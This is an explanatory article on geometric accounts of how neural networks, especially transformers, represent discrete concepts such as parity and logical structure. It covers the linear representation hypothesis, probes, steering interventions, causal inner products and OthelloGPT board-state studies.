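# How neural networks represent discrete concepts and logical structure: the geometric accounts

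## How can a network's activity be treated as geometry?

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through long chains of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers used in this arithmetic, the network's parameters, until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn in this way to sort numbers into odd and even and to respond to the word "not", without anyone programming rules for either. Geometric accounts of these abilities treat each list of numbers inside the network as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They describe a category as a direction, region or curve in that space, and a rule as a fact about where the points lie.

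The accounts differ in which geometric facts matter. Some require only that a flat boundary separate two groups of points, while others depend on distances or on whether a shape is in one piece.

### One sentence inside a transformer

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next. For the prompt "So long and thanks for", *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives illustrative probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To write text, the program picks one of these words, appends it to the prompt and repeats the calculation. Strictly, the model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. A short English word is usually one token, while the German word "Trägheit" takes three.

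Most large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer first looks up each token of the prompt in a table that holds one vector, or list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary, and combines that vector with information about the token's position (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*). The vectors had 512 entries in the original transformer. They have 12,288 in GPT-3 and 16,384 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

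The five vectors for "So long and thanks for" then pass through a stack of blocks, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each block contains two kinds of layer. An attention layer gives each token a weighted mixture of information from itself and the tokens before it. A feedforward layer works on one token's vector at a time. It takes weighted sums of the entries, adds a constant called a bias to each, replaces every negative result with zero, and takes weighted sums again. Each layer adds its output to the vector it started from, so at any depth a token's vector is its original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

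After the last block, the model compares the final vector at "for" with a vector for each token in the vocabulary to get a score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "all" is about 0.29 higher than the logit for "the", then "all" is a third more probable, which is the ratio of 0.44 to 0.33.

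An activation is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input; in a transformer, that usually means at one layer and one token. In a model that works from left to right, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Jurafsky and Martin compare "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with the same sentence ending in "wide". "It" means the chicken in the first and the road in the second, but the model has the same activation at "it" in both because the sentences are identical up to that word. Only the activations from "tired" or "wide" onwards can differ between the two meanings. Any result about what the network represents therefore depends on which token the researcher takes the activation from.

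### Angles and boundaries

A network's activity can be treated as geometry by taking all the numbers in a layer together as one point in what researchers call activation space. Interpreting each number separately is harder because, as Bau (2024) notes in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, some individual neurons seem to encode a specific concept but many others have no clear meaning of their own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues give a further reason for the residual stream: one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. No individual coordinate therefore has special standing, but the rotation preserves how the points lie relative to one another.

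Two dimensions are enough to show the tools. Take three activations, p = (3, 4), q = (4, 3) and r = (−4, 3). The inner product, or dot product, of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results:

p · q = 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24

p · r = 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0

Two vectors are orthogonal, meaning at a right angle, when their inner product is zero. The inner product also scales with length. Doubling q to (8, 6) doubles its inner product with p to 48, although q still points the same way. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing the inner product by both lengths. All three original vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity of p and q is 24/25, or 0.96, and it stays at 0.96 after the doubling. Cosine similarity ranges from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions.

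Transformers also compute inner products themselves. An attention layer computes its attention weights from the inner products between a vector derived from the current token and a vector derived from each token it can attend to. Each logit is the inner product of the final activation and one token's vector.

We can get a yes or a no from a position x by checking whether its inner product with a direction w exceeds a threshold. If w = (1, 1) and the threshold is 5, the inner products of p, q and r with w are 7, 7 and −1, so p and q get a yes and r gets a no. The points whose inner product with w is exactly 5 form a straight line. In three dimensions this boundary would be a plane, and in higher dimensions it is called a hyperplane. Everything on one side of it is a half-space. It is often easier to include the threshold in the formula as a bias, w · x + b with b = −5, and check only whether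 the result is positive.

When a language model chooses between two words, such as "odd" and "even", a hyperplane divides the final activations that favour one from those that favour the other. The logit for "odd" is larger when the final activation has a positive inner product with the vector for "odd" minus the vector for "even". That difference is a direction, and the hyperplane lies where the inner product with it is zero. It is an empirical question whether anything so simple holds in earlier layers, for properties that have no word of their own in the output. Researchers call such a property a feature when the network's activations carry it, though the term has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions without firmly committing to any. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features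 as directions or other linear subspaces.

### Discrete concepts and logical structure

A concept is discrete if an input either has it or does not. Seven and three are both odd, and neither is more odd than the other, whereas size varies by degree. The activations that represent a discrete concept can still vary continuously. Those on the "odd" side of a boundary can lie at any distance from it, and the probability of the word "odd" can take any value between 0 and 1.

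Logical structure is the way in which such yes-or-no properties combine. NOT turns a true statement into a false one and the reverse. The other basic operations take two statements, here "the number is even" and "the number is greater than 5":

| Number | Even? | Greater than 5? | Even AND greater than 5 | Even OR greater than 5 | Even XOR greater than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | yes | true | true | false |
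| 4 | yes | no | false | true | true |
| 7 | no | yes | false | true | true |
| 3 | no | no | false | false | false |

AND is true when both statements are true, and OR is true when at least one is. XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one is. XOR can be built from simpler operations. For example, "even XOR greater than 5" means "even OR greater than 5, and NOT both". Splitting an operation into simpler ones may matter a good deal for a network that works in several steps.

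Inclusion is a one-way relation between whole categories. Every dog is a mammal, but some mammals, such as cats, are not dogs. A geometric account of categories has to reproduce this asymmetry. Similarity alone cannot, because "dog" is as similar to "mammal" as "mammal" is to "dog".

### Three ways to move the points

Researchers often compare two arrangements of the same inputs, such as the numbers 1 to 9 at two different layers or under two different prompts. They look at what kind of map transforms one arrangement into the other.

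An isometry is a transformation that leaves every distance unchanged, like sliding, turning or flipping a stiff card with the points drawn on it. Angles within the drawing also stay the same, but cosine similarity between activations may change, because it measures angles from the origin, which does not move with the card. For example, sliding p and r ten units to the right, to (13, 4) and (6, 3), keeps the distance between them the same but raises their cosine similarity from 0 to about 0.99. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) observes that subtracting the average activation first removes this effect. A cosine similarity reported without that step is hard to interpret.

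An affine map is a linear map followed by a shift. One example is the change in a drawing on a rubber sheet when someone pulls the sheet evenly in one direction. Squares become rectangles or slanted parallelograms. Straight lines stay straight, parallel lines stay parallel, and a point halfway between two others stays halfway, but distances and angles can change. Stretching the horizontal coordinate threefold moves p, q and r to (9, 4), (12, 3) and (−12, 3). The distance from p to q grows from 1.4 to 3.2, and the right angle between p and r opens to about 142 degrees. The yes-or-no reading can still stay the same, because replacing the direction (1, 1) with (1/3, 1) restores the three scores of 7, 7 and −1. Yao and colleagues show more generally that for any affine map that can be undone, a matching change of direction and bias preserves every score.

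The same freedom exists inside a network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues imagine applying a random linear map to a model's word vectors and its inverse to the weights that follow. The model's outputs stay the same, but the distances between its word vectors can change. A researcher who attaches meaning to those distances therefore needs a further argument for doing so.

A homeomorphism is a continuous map whose inverse is also continuous. The rubber sheet can now bend and stretch unevenly, but it can't be torn or glued to itself. A circle can become the outline of a heart, but not a figure of eight, which would require merging two of its points, or two separate loops, which would require a cut. Straight lines can become curved, which can help separate classes. For example, if three points lie at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the middle one belongs to a different class from the outer two, no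 straight line separates the classes. An affine map can't help, because it leaves the middle point in the middle. Raising every point by the square of its horizontal coordinate moves the outer points to height 4 and leaves the middle one at 0, so a horizontal line at height 2 separates them. Bending the sheet has made the classes linearly separable, meaning that one flat boundary is enough to divide them.

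Every isometry is an affine map, and every invertible affine map is a homeomorphism, so the claim that a network's map is an isometry is the strongest of the three and the easiest to refute. The network's layers need not be any of these kinds of map. For example, a feedforward layer that replaces negative numbers with zero glues −1 and −5 together by sending both to zero, which a homeomorphism cannot do.

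### Neighbours with opposite answers

Much of networks' ability to generalise comes from their tendency to treat nearby vectors alike. If two activations are close, their scores along any given direction are also close, differing by at most the distance between the activations times the length of the direction vector. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "difficult" and "hard", which appear near similar words. A learner that places the two close together can apply much of what it has learned about one to the other.

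Numbers show the same kind of arrangement. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences such as "I have a total of 3 apples" and recorded the activation at the number, using a layer three quarters of the way through each of several language models. The closer two numbers were in size, the higher the cosine similarity of their activations, with a nearly perfect fit in the two models whose results they present in detail. They excluded sentences about odd, even and prime numbers from this fit because the activations there had a different structure. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* reports that models' similarity judgements also depend on how closely the strings of digits resemble each other. String resemblance can hardly explain the ordering of the single digits, since any two of them differ by exactly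 one character.

Parity does not follow this order. The neighbours 2 and 3 differ in parity, while 2 and 8 are far apart but both even. If the activations encoded only size, the numbers would lie along a single line, and no threshold on it could separate even from odd, because a cut that separates 2 from 3 leaves 1 on the same side as 2. Zhang, Lin and Chen (2026), in *The Geometric Price of Discrete Logic*, describe this as a fundamental tension between continuous meaning and discrete logic.

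Numbers can be arranged by size and still be separated by parity, because activation space has many dimensions. For example, if each even number n is at (n, 0.5) and each odd number n is at (n, −0.5), then 3 is still closer to 2 than 4 is, but the horizontal axis separates odd from even. Hu and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Qwen2.5-Math, a language model with extra training on mathematics, where the direction from odd to even was at 88.8 degrees to the direction of increasing size. The angle alone is weak evidence, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. The sentences they used were also about parity. One was "The set of odd numbers includes three", so the activation at "three" may reflect the earlier word "odd" as well as a property of the number. It remains unclear whether a trained network already separates 2 and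 3 along some direction before anyone asks about parity, or whether the question moves the points, and if it does, how much of their original arrangement survives.

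## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim, and does it require distances to be preserved?

The linear representation hypothesis grew out of a regularity in word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig looked at the vectors that a language model of the time had learned for words. They found that the step from one word to another was often nearly the same for pairs of words in the same relation:

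king − queen ≈ man − woman

If the two differences are equal, a single vector represents the change from male to female, and adding it to "king" gives roughly "queen". This pattern is less consistent than the famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

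Elhage, Hume and colleagues stated the linear representation hypothesis in general form in 2022, saying that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" that year and 447 in 2025. In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and described giving up on the question of whether it was true to work out what it meant.

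The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, that all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak form, that some are. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and there are several, such as the circle on which some language models place the days of the week. Lee and colleagues point out that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the hypothesis didn't cover the feature in question.

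There is also a broader version, in which a feature may take up several dimensions. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write the activation for an input x as a sum over the features present in it:

activation(x) = Σ ρ_f(x) v_f(x)

Here ρ_f(x) is how strongly feature f is present, and v_f(x) is a vector of length 1 inside a subspace belonging to f. If v_f(x) is the same for every input, the feature is a single direction, as in the 2022 statement. If v_f(x) can change direction within the subspace, the feature can take many values, so the days of the week, for example, can be arranged in a circle.

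### Subspace, measurement and intervention

Even for one feature, "represented as a direction" has at least three meanings in the literature. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) set out to connect them in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In the subspace sense, the vector differences between "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman" and all similar pairs lie along one line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on activations) can predict the feature. In the intervention sense, adding a fixed vector to an activation, a technique known as steering, changes the feature and nothing else.

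Park and colleagues limit themselves to concepts that can change in isolation, such as male to female or English to French, and to the last step of a language model. Write λ for the final activation and γ(y) for the vector of an output word y. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are the difference between the two words' logits:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the subspace sense holds, every male-to-female difference is a positive multiple of one direction γ̄. The log-odds are then α(λ · γ̄), where only α depends on the word pair. The shared direction is therefore a linear probe, and may be better than a trained one. If most French text were about men, a probe trained to detect French could also respond to maleness, whereas a direction built from matched word pairs would not.

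Intervention needs a direction among the final activations instead of the word vectors. Compare the prompts "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". If the activations for all such pairs differ along a common direction λ̄, then adding λ̄ raises the odds of "queen" over "king" but leaves the odds of the French "roi" over "king" alone. Park and colleagues prove that this λ̄ has a positive inner product with the probe for its own concept and an inner product of zero with the probe for every causally separable concept, meaning one that can vary freely of it. (English-to-French and male-to-female are causally separable. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since a word can't be in both target languages.)

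A steering vector must not change the readings of other concepts' probes, but it need not point in the same direction as its own probe. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the direction that represents a feature can be almost orthogonal to the direction that reads it. They must be closely aligned only if both vectors have lengths near 1.

### The causal inner product

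Comparing directions by cosine similarity requires an inner product, and training does not single one out. The reason is the freedom that Elhage, Hume and colleagues pointed to. If an invertible matrix A transforms the word vectors, its inverse transpose, written A⁻ᵀ, can cancel the change in the final activations:

(A⁻ᵀλ) · (Aγ) = λ · γ

The angle between the directions for "female" and "French" can be quite different in the two versions, but a training objective that depends only on the probabilities has the same value for both.

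Park and colleagues therefore add a requirement of their own, that causally separable concepts be orthogonal. They call an inner product that meets it a causal inner product. To estimate one, they assume that learning whether a random vocabulary word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. Using the formula amounts to rescaling the cloud of word vectors until it has the same spread in every direction, a step known as whitening, and then taking the ordinary inner product. It also turns a probe into a steering vector, λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄, so in the rescaled space the three senses share one direction. The choice isn't forced, however. In a space of d dimensions the orthogonality requirement leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues set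 them all to 1 without a principle for doing so.

In LLaMA-2, Meta's language model, most of the 27 concepts they examined were nearly orthogonal under this inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, argues that this is weaker support than it seems, because the same orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Whitening alone can make concepts nearly orthogonal even if they are not causally separable.

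The derivation also depends on the softmax, so it covers only the final layer. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, but others have cited their theorems to support claims about the middle of the network, where experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a corresponding inner product for internal activations, and *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) estimates its matrix as the inverse of the average of kkᵀ over 100,000 activations k. The angles between the activations for 128 Wikidata entities were systematically off 90 degrees under the ordinary inner product, but centred close to 90 degrees under the new one. However, nearly the same result is expected for any set of activations. After the rescaling, the average squared length of an activation is d, the number of dimensions, while two activations drawn independently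 have an average inner product of at most 1. With d in the thousands, the angles should be near 90 degrees whether or not the inner product captures anything about meaning.

### What survives a change of coordinates

Yao and colleagues ask which statements about a feature stay true when a given kind of map transforms the activations, rather than choosing an inner product. They conclude that "linear representation" covers several kinds of mathematical object, which change in different ways under these maps.

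A small example shows how. Let the activation for a number n be (n, 1) if n is even and (n, −1) if it is odd, so that size varies along (1, 0) and parity along (0, 1). Now apply the matrix

A = [2 1; 1 1]

which sends (x, y) to (2x + y, x + y).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation for 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Activation for 2 | (2, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Activation for 3 | (3, −1) | (5, 2) |
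| Cosine similarity of 1 and 2 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Cosine similarity of 1 and 3 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Cosine similarity of 2 and 3 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Displacement from odd towards even | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Probe for parity | (0, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Probe's scores for 1, 2 and 3 | −1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, −1 |

All three cosines have changed, and they would also change if we subtracted the average activation first. The distance between 2 and 3 has shrunk from 2.2 to 1, while the distance between 1 and 2 has grown from 2.2 to 5. The classes are exactly as separable as before, with the same scores.

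The displacement, which is the kind of vector used in steering, transforms in the same way as the activations, so v becomes Av. To keep the probe's scores the same, its weight vector w must become A⁻ᵀw. If the map also shifts every activation by a vector t, the displacement is still Av because the shift cancels in a difference, but the probe's bias must fall by (A⁻ᵀw) · t.

In superposition, a network stores more features than its activation space has dimensions. Each feature adds a term xᵢWᵢ to the activation, where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and xᵢ is its amount, so the activation is b + Σ xᵢWᵢ, with b constant. The map changes each Wᵢ to AWᵢ and b to Ab + t, but doesn't change the amounts. For example, the activation for 3 changes from 3 × (1, 0) − (0, 1) to 3 × (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (5, 2).

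Before the map, the probe and the displacement for parity were the same pair of numbers. Afterwards they are 72 degrees apart, so they are no longer interchangeable. Adding twice the displacement to the image of 3 gives (7, 4), the image of (3, 1), which is even and still has size 3. Adding 0.4 times the probe also brings the parity score to 1, but it gives (4.6, 2.8), the image of (1.8, 1), so the size drops from 3 to 1.8. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probes into displacements that works consistently under all invertible linear maps is the useless one that turns every probe into zero. Any useful conversion needs an inner product. Researchers often skip the conversion because a computer stores probes and displacements as lists of the same length.

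How much a claim can say depends on which maps it has to survive:

| Type of map | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| Affine (invertible) | separability by a hyperplane, the dimension of a subspace, whether subspaces intersect |
| Similarity: an isometry combined with uniform enlargement or shrinking | all of the above, plus angles between directions and ratios of distances |
| Isometry | all of the above, plus distances and the lengths of steering vectors |

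Yao and colleagues conclude that every version of the hypothesis can be stated without an inner product. Researchers use one when they report cosines and lengths as evidence. In the example, the angle between the directions for size and parity shrinks from 90 to 18 degrees, and both properties remain perfectly readable. The near-right angle that Hu and colleagues measured between the same two properties is therefore an additional finding about one model's coordinates, since the properties could have been linearly separable without it.

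Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a particular trained network are facts about that network, but they argue that a researcher who wants to make a more general claim must show that the angles recur across training runs.

### A version that can fail

Lee and colleagues want a hypothesis that an experiment can refute, and they get one by giving up the general claim. Their definition first fixes a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The feature comes with a correct answer y(x) for each input x, a measure of error called a loss, and a tolerance ε. The layer represents the feature linearly if there are a matrix W and a bias b such that

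average over the dataset of loss(W · activation(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

For parity, the condition might be that a linear probe on layer 20 of a given model misclassifies at most 1% of the numbers in a given set of sentences. Each of these details matters, as does the definition of the concept. For example, "gender" has meant the relation between "king" and "queen" in one study and bias in sentences about nurses in another, and a result for one is no evidence about the other.

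This condition requires only that the information be present in linear form. To show that the model also uses the information, Lee and colleagues require that intervening on the representation change the output in the corresponding way, which a probe alone can't establish.

The definition doesn't involve distances between activations, and applying an invertible affine map to the activations doesn't change whether they satisfy it, because W and b can be adjusted to match. The dataset does have to be large, because a hyperplane can almost always separate nine points in a space of thousands of dimensions, however they are divided into two groups. A probe that sorts nine averaged activations into odd and even is therefore not evidence of a linear representation unless it also succeeds on new ones.

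### Where preserved distances come in

The clearest argument for preserved distances comes from Modell and colleagues, who derive them from extra assumptions. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the years of a century. Their first hypothesis is that values and unit-length representation vectors match one to one, and continuously. Together with a mild technical condition, this makes the map from values to vectors a homeomorphism, which can stretch distances freely. Their second hypothesis is that, for values close together, cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between them:

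cosine similarity = g(d²), with g′(0) < 0

The rest is geometry. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Since g(0) = 1, this is approximately −2g′(0)d² when d is small. Each small step from one value to the next therefore becomes a step √(−2g′(0)) times as long, and adding up the steps gives the theorem:

length of path among the representations = √(−2g′(0)) × length of path among the values

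This is an isometry up to a choice of unit, but only for distances along the curve or surface on which the representations lie. Straight-line distances can still differ. For example, opposite points on a circle of radius 1 are about 3.14 apart along the circle but 2 apart in a straight line. The theorem does not apply to discrete concepts, because no continuous path leads from "odd" to "even".

Modell and colleagues also checked whether real representations behave this way. In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century lie almost perfectly in order along a curve, but distances along the curve do not match the number of years between them, because recent years are further apart. When they measured time on a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation rose to 0.99. They introduced this scale after the plain one failed, so the fit is more a description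 of the curve than a successful prediction.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, measured a different isometry, between a model's activations and its outputs. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four months after January?" and fitted one curve through the average activations for each answer and another through the output probabilities. Distances along the two curves were close to proportional, with correlations from 0.89 for months to 0.999 for letters and ages. Correlations were lower for straight-line distances between activations, falling to 0.36 for ages. Wurgaft and colleagues describe ordinary steering as assuming a Euclidean geometry, which is true in that it moves activations along straight lines. But a straight line is straight under every inner product, so steering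 doesn't assume a particular set of distances.

Such isometries do not appear in every model, even within one family. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) correlates the distances between time horizons with distances along a fitted curve. It finds that the correlation rises with depth in three of four Qwen model sizes but falls to 0.14 in Qwen3-4B.

Zhang and colleagues say the linear representation hypothesis itself assumes that changes of task are isometries. On their account, researchers presume that a new context shifts all concepts together and nearly preserves the distances between them, an idea for which they cite Hu and colleagues. The assumption is understandable, because adding one fixed vector to every activation, as in simple steering, is an isometry. But Hu and colleagues tested how well the arrangements match instead of presuming that they do. They used the best-fitting combination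 of shift, rotation and uniform scaling to align the numbers 1 to 9 in one task with the same numbers in another. The average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. They also tried more flexible linear maps, found a poorer fit for parity and primality, and allowed that some of the changes between tasks might not be linear.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that context moves concepts with many close neighbours in meaning less than it moves others. This means context does not apply the same shift to every concept, but it doesn't rule out every isometry, since a rotation also moves some points further than others.

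*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares two ways of mapping between different language models: a rotation, which preserves distances, and a general linear map, which can change them. Researchers fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry steering vectors for 300 other words from one model into another. They then measured side effects on the rest of the vocabulary, such as whether steering towards "dog" also favoured "puppy". Halfway through the network, these effects had a correlation of 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own vectors. The best linear map reached 0.85. Rotation therefore captures most of the relationship, but allowing distances to change improves the match.

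A linear map need not preserve distances. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) proves that a linear map can connect two sets of concept vectors if the same weighted sums hold in both, but that the map cannot be an isometry (a distance-preserving map) if even one pair of concepts has different inner products in the two sets. If a question about parity turns out to increase the distance between the representations of 2 and 3, that would count against an isometry between the two contexts, but not against the linear representation hypothesis, as long as a hyperplane still separates the odd numbers from the even ones.

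## What have probes, interventions and feature dictionaries found?

The most closely studied evidence for directions comes from a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input listed only the squares played, with no information about the board, colours or rules. Its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of cases. The rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, so the network had not simply memorised games.

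### One board, two descriptions

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty, to test whether OthelloGPT's activations encoded the state of the board. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than about 27% for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear way.

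In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned this conclusion for the same network by instead classifying each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move.

| Probe | Classes | Accuracy at worst layer | Accuracy at best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
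| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Black normally moves on odd-numbered turns, so "mine" means black on odd turns and white on even ones, which is an XOR of colour and turn. A direction that separates mine from yours therefore also separates black from white, but with the sign reversed on even turns. A linear probe for black and white has to use one direction for every turn, while its training examples from odd and even turns require opposite directions. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, but only mine and yours is linear in this network. A researcher who concludes that a representation is nonlinear may therefore only have chosen the wrong concept.

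Models other than OthelloGPT also represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and used an unsupervised method to recover the board from them with up to 99% accuracy.

With 64 squares and three possible states for each, the linear probes amount to 192 directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, showed that these directions are built from shared parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state, and turns the activation into a matrix B by a linear map. The score for "square s is in state c" is then

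score(s, c) = r_s · (B f_c)

A version of this probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. With full-size square vectors, the probe also reproduced the directions of the separately trained probes almost perfectly. Since B depends linearly on the activation, each score is still an inner product with a fixed direction, so the result is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. But a list of 192 directions doesn't show that "D4 is mine" shares one component with "D4 is yours" and another with "E5 is mine".

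### From decoding to use

A probe alone cannot show that the network uses a direction, so Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. This is good evidence that OthelloGPT uses these directions to predict moves.

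Li and colleagues had already achieved almost the same effect, with 0.12 errors, by adjusting activations step by step until their nonlinear probe decoded the altered board. Two interventions based on opposite assumptions about the geometry thus passed the same causal test. Li and colleagues' intervention had shown that the network used information about the board, but not that it stored this information nonlinearly.

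The board also does not explain every prediction. In the second half of a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that it has other ways of finding them. The intervention still worked in that half of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues also found that intervening at too few layers did not change the predictions, possibly because later layers can still use older information in the residual stream. A failed intervention at a single layer is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use a feature.

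Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, extended the search from board states to rules. Their linear probes accurately separate legal from illegal moves, and also distinguish a move onto an occupied square from one that traps nothing or is out of turn. They left causal tests to future work, so it is unknown whether the network uses these directions. They also tried to detect illegal moves without labels, using the distance between the activations for consecutive moves, and got an AUROC of about 0.68. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one, so 0.5 is chance. The distances therefore carry some information about legality, but their distributions for legal and illegal moves overlap heavily.

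A probe may be able to decode the board almost perfectly from a network that has mostly memorised sequences rather than learned a coherent model of the game. Cao and colleagues infer this from work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. When two different openings led to the same board, that network could predict a move after one and reject it after the other.

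### What a score has to beat

The linear probe for black and white was 75% accurate on the Othello board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated that a classifier could reach 80% if it knew who had placed each disc but ignored every later change of colour. The probe's score is therefore no evidence that the network keeps track of colour changes in that form. For "mine" and "yours", the corresponding baseline was 81%, and the linear probe recovered 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score.

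The same check weakens some well-known results on language models. Probes on Llama-2-Chat had identified users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98% accuracy. Garg reached 92 to 98% by counting short sequences of words and characters in the conversations, whose writers had been playing roles meant to reveal those attributes. The model may still represent the attributes, but these scores can't show that it does. Results for the coordinates of places were mixed. At world scale, Llama-2's activations predicted locations considerably better than the spelling of place names did. Within New York City, spelling alone explained 33% of the variation in location, while the probes explained 22% in the smaller model and 36% in the larger one.

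Another control is to probe a network with random weights, which shows how much information survives without any training. The result depends on the details of the control. Probes reached about 73% accuracy on the random network in Li and colleagues' study, but only 34 to 37% on the one in Nanda and colleagues' study. The second baseline is easy to beat, since answering "empty" for every square would score higher.

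To test the probe itself, researchers shuffle the labels and train it again. If it fits the shuffled labels as well as the real ones, its fit to the real ones is little evidence that the network represents the concept. The corresponding control for an intervention is to replace the steering vector with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector changes the output just as much, the effect may come from disturbing the network rather than from the chosen direction.

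### Causal tests that anything can pass

The interchange intervention is a more demanding causal test. Suppose the hypothesis is that some layer stores whether a number is odd or even. A researcher runs the network on 4 and on 7, copies the supposed parity part of the activation for 7 into the activation for 4, and lets the network continue. If it now answers "odd", the test has succeeded for that pair.

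Finding the parity part requires an alignment map, a reversible change of coordinates after which some coordinates stand for parity. The survey by Lee and colleagues gives the formula for a common method in which this map is a rotation R:

new activation = Rᵀ[(I − Π)R h₄ + ΠR h₇]

Here h₄ and h₇ are the two activations, and Π keeps only the coordinates for parity. Because R is a rotation, those coordinates correspond to a linear subspace of the original space.

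Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that allowing nonlinear maps makes the test too easy, though it seems natural to allow them if features can be nonlinear. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm. In one experiment, such maps scored perfectly on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

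In the parity example, a flexible map could pair 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, and describe each activation by its pair and its parity. Copying the parity of 7 into the description of 4 gives "the odd member of the pair 4 and 5". The reverse map turns this description into the network's ordinary activation for 5, so the network outputs "odd". The test would succeed even at the first layer, where the network has only looked up the token, because the map itself computes the parity.

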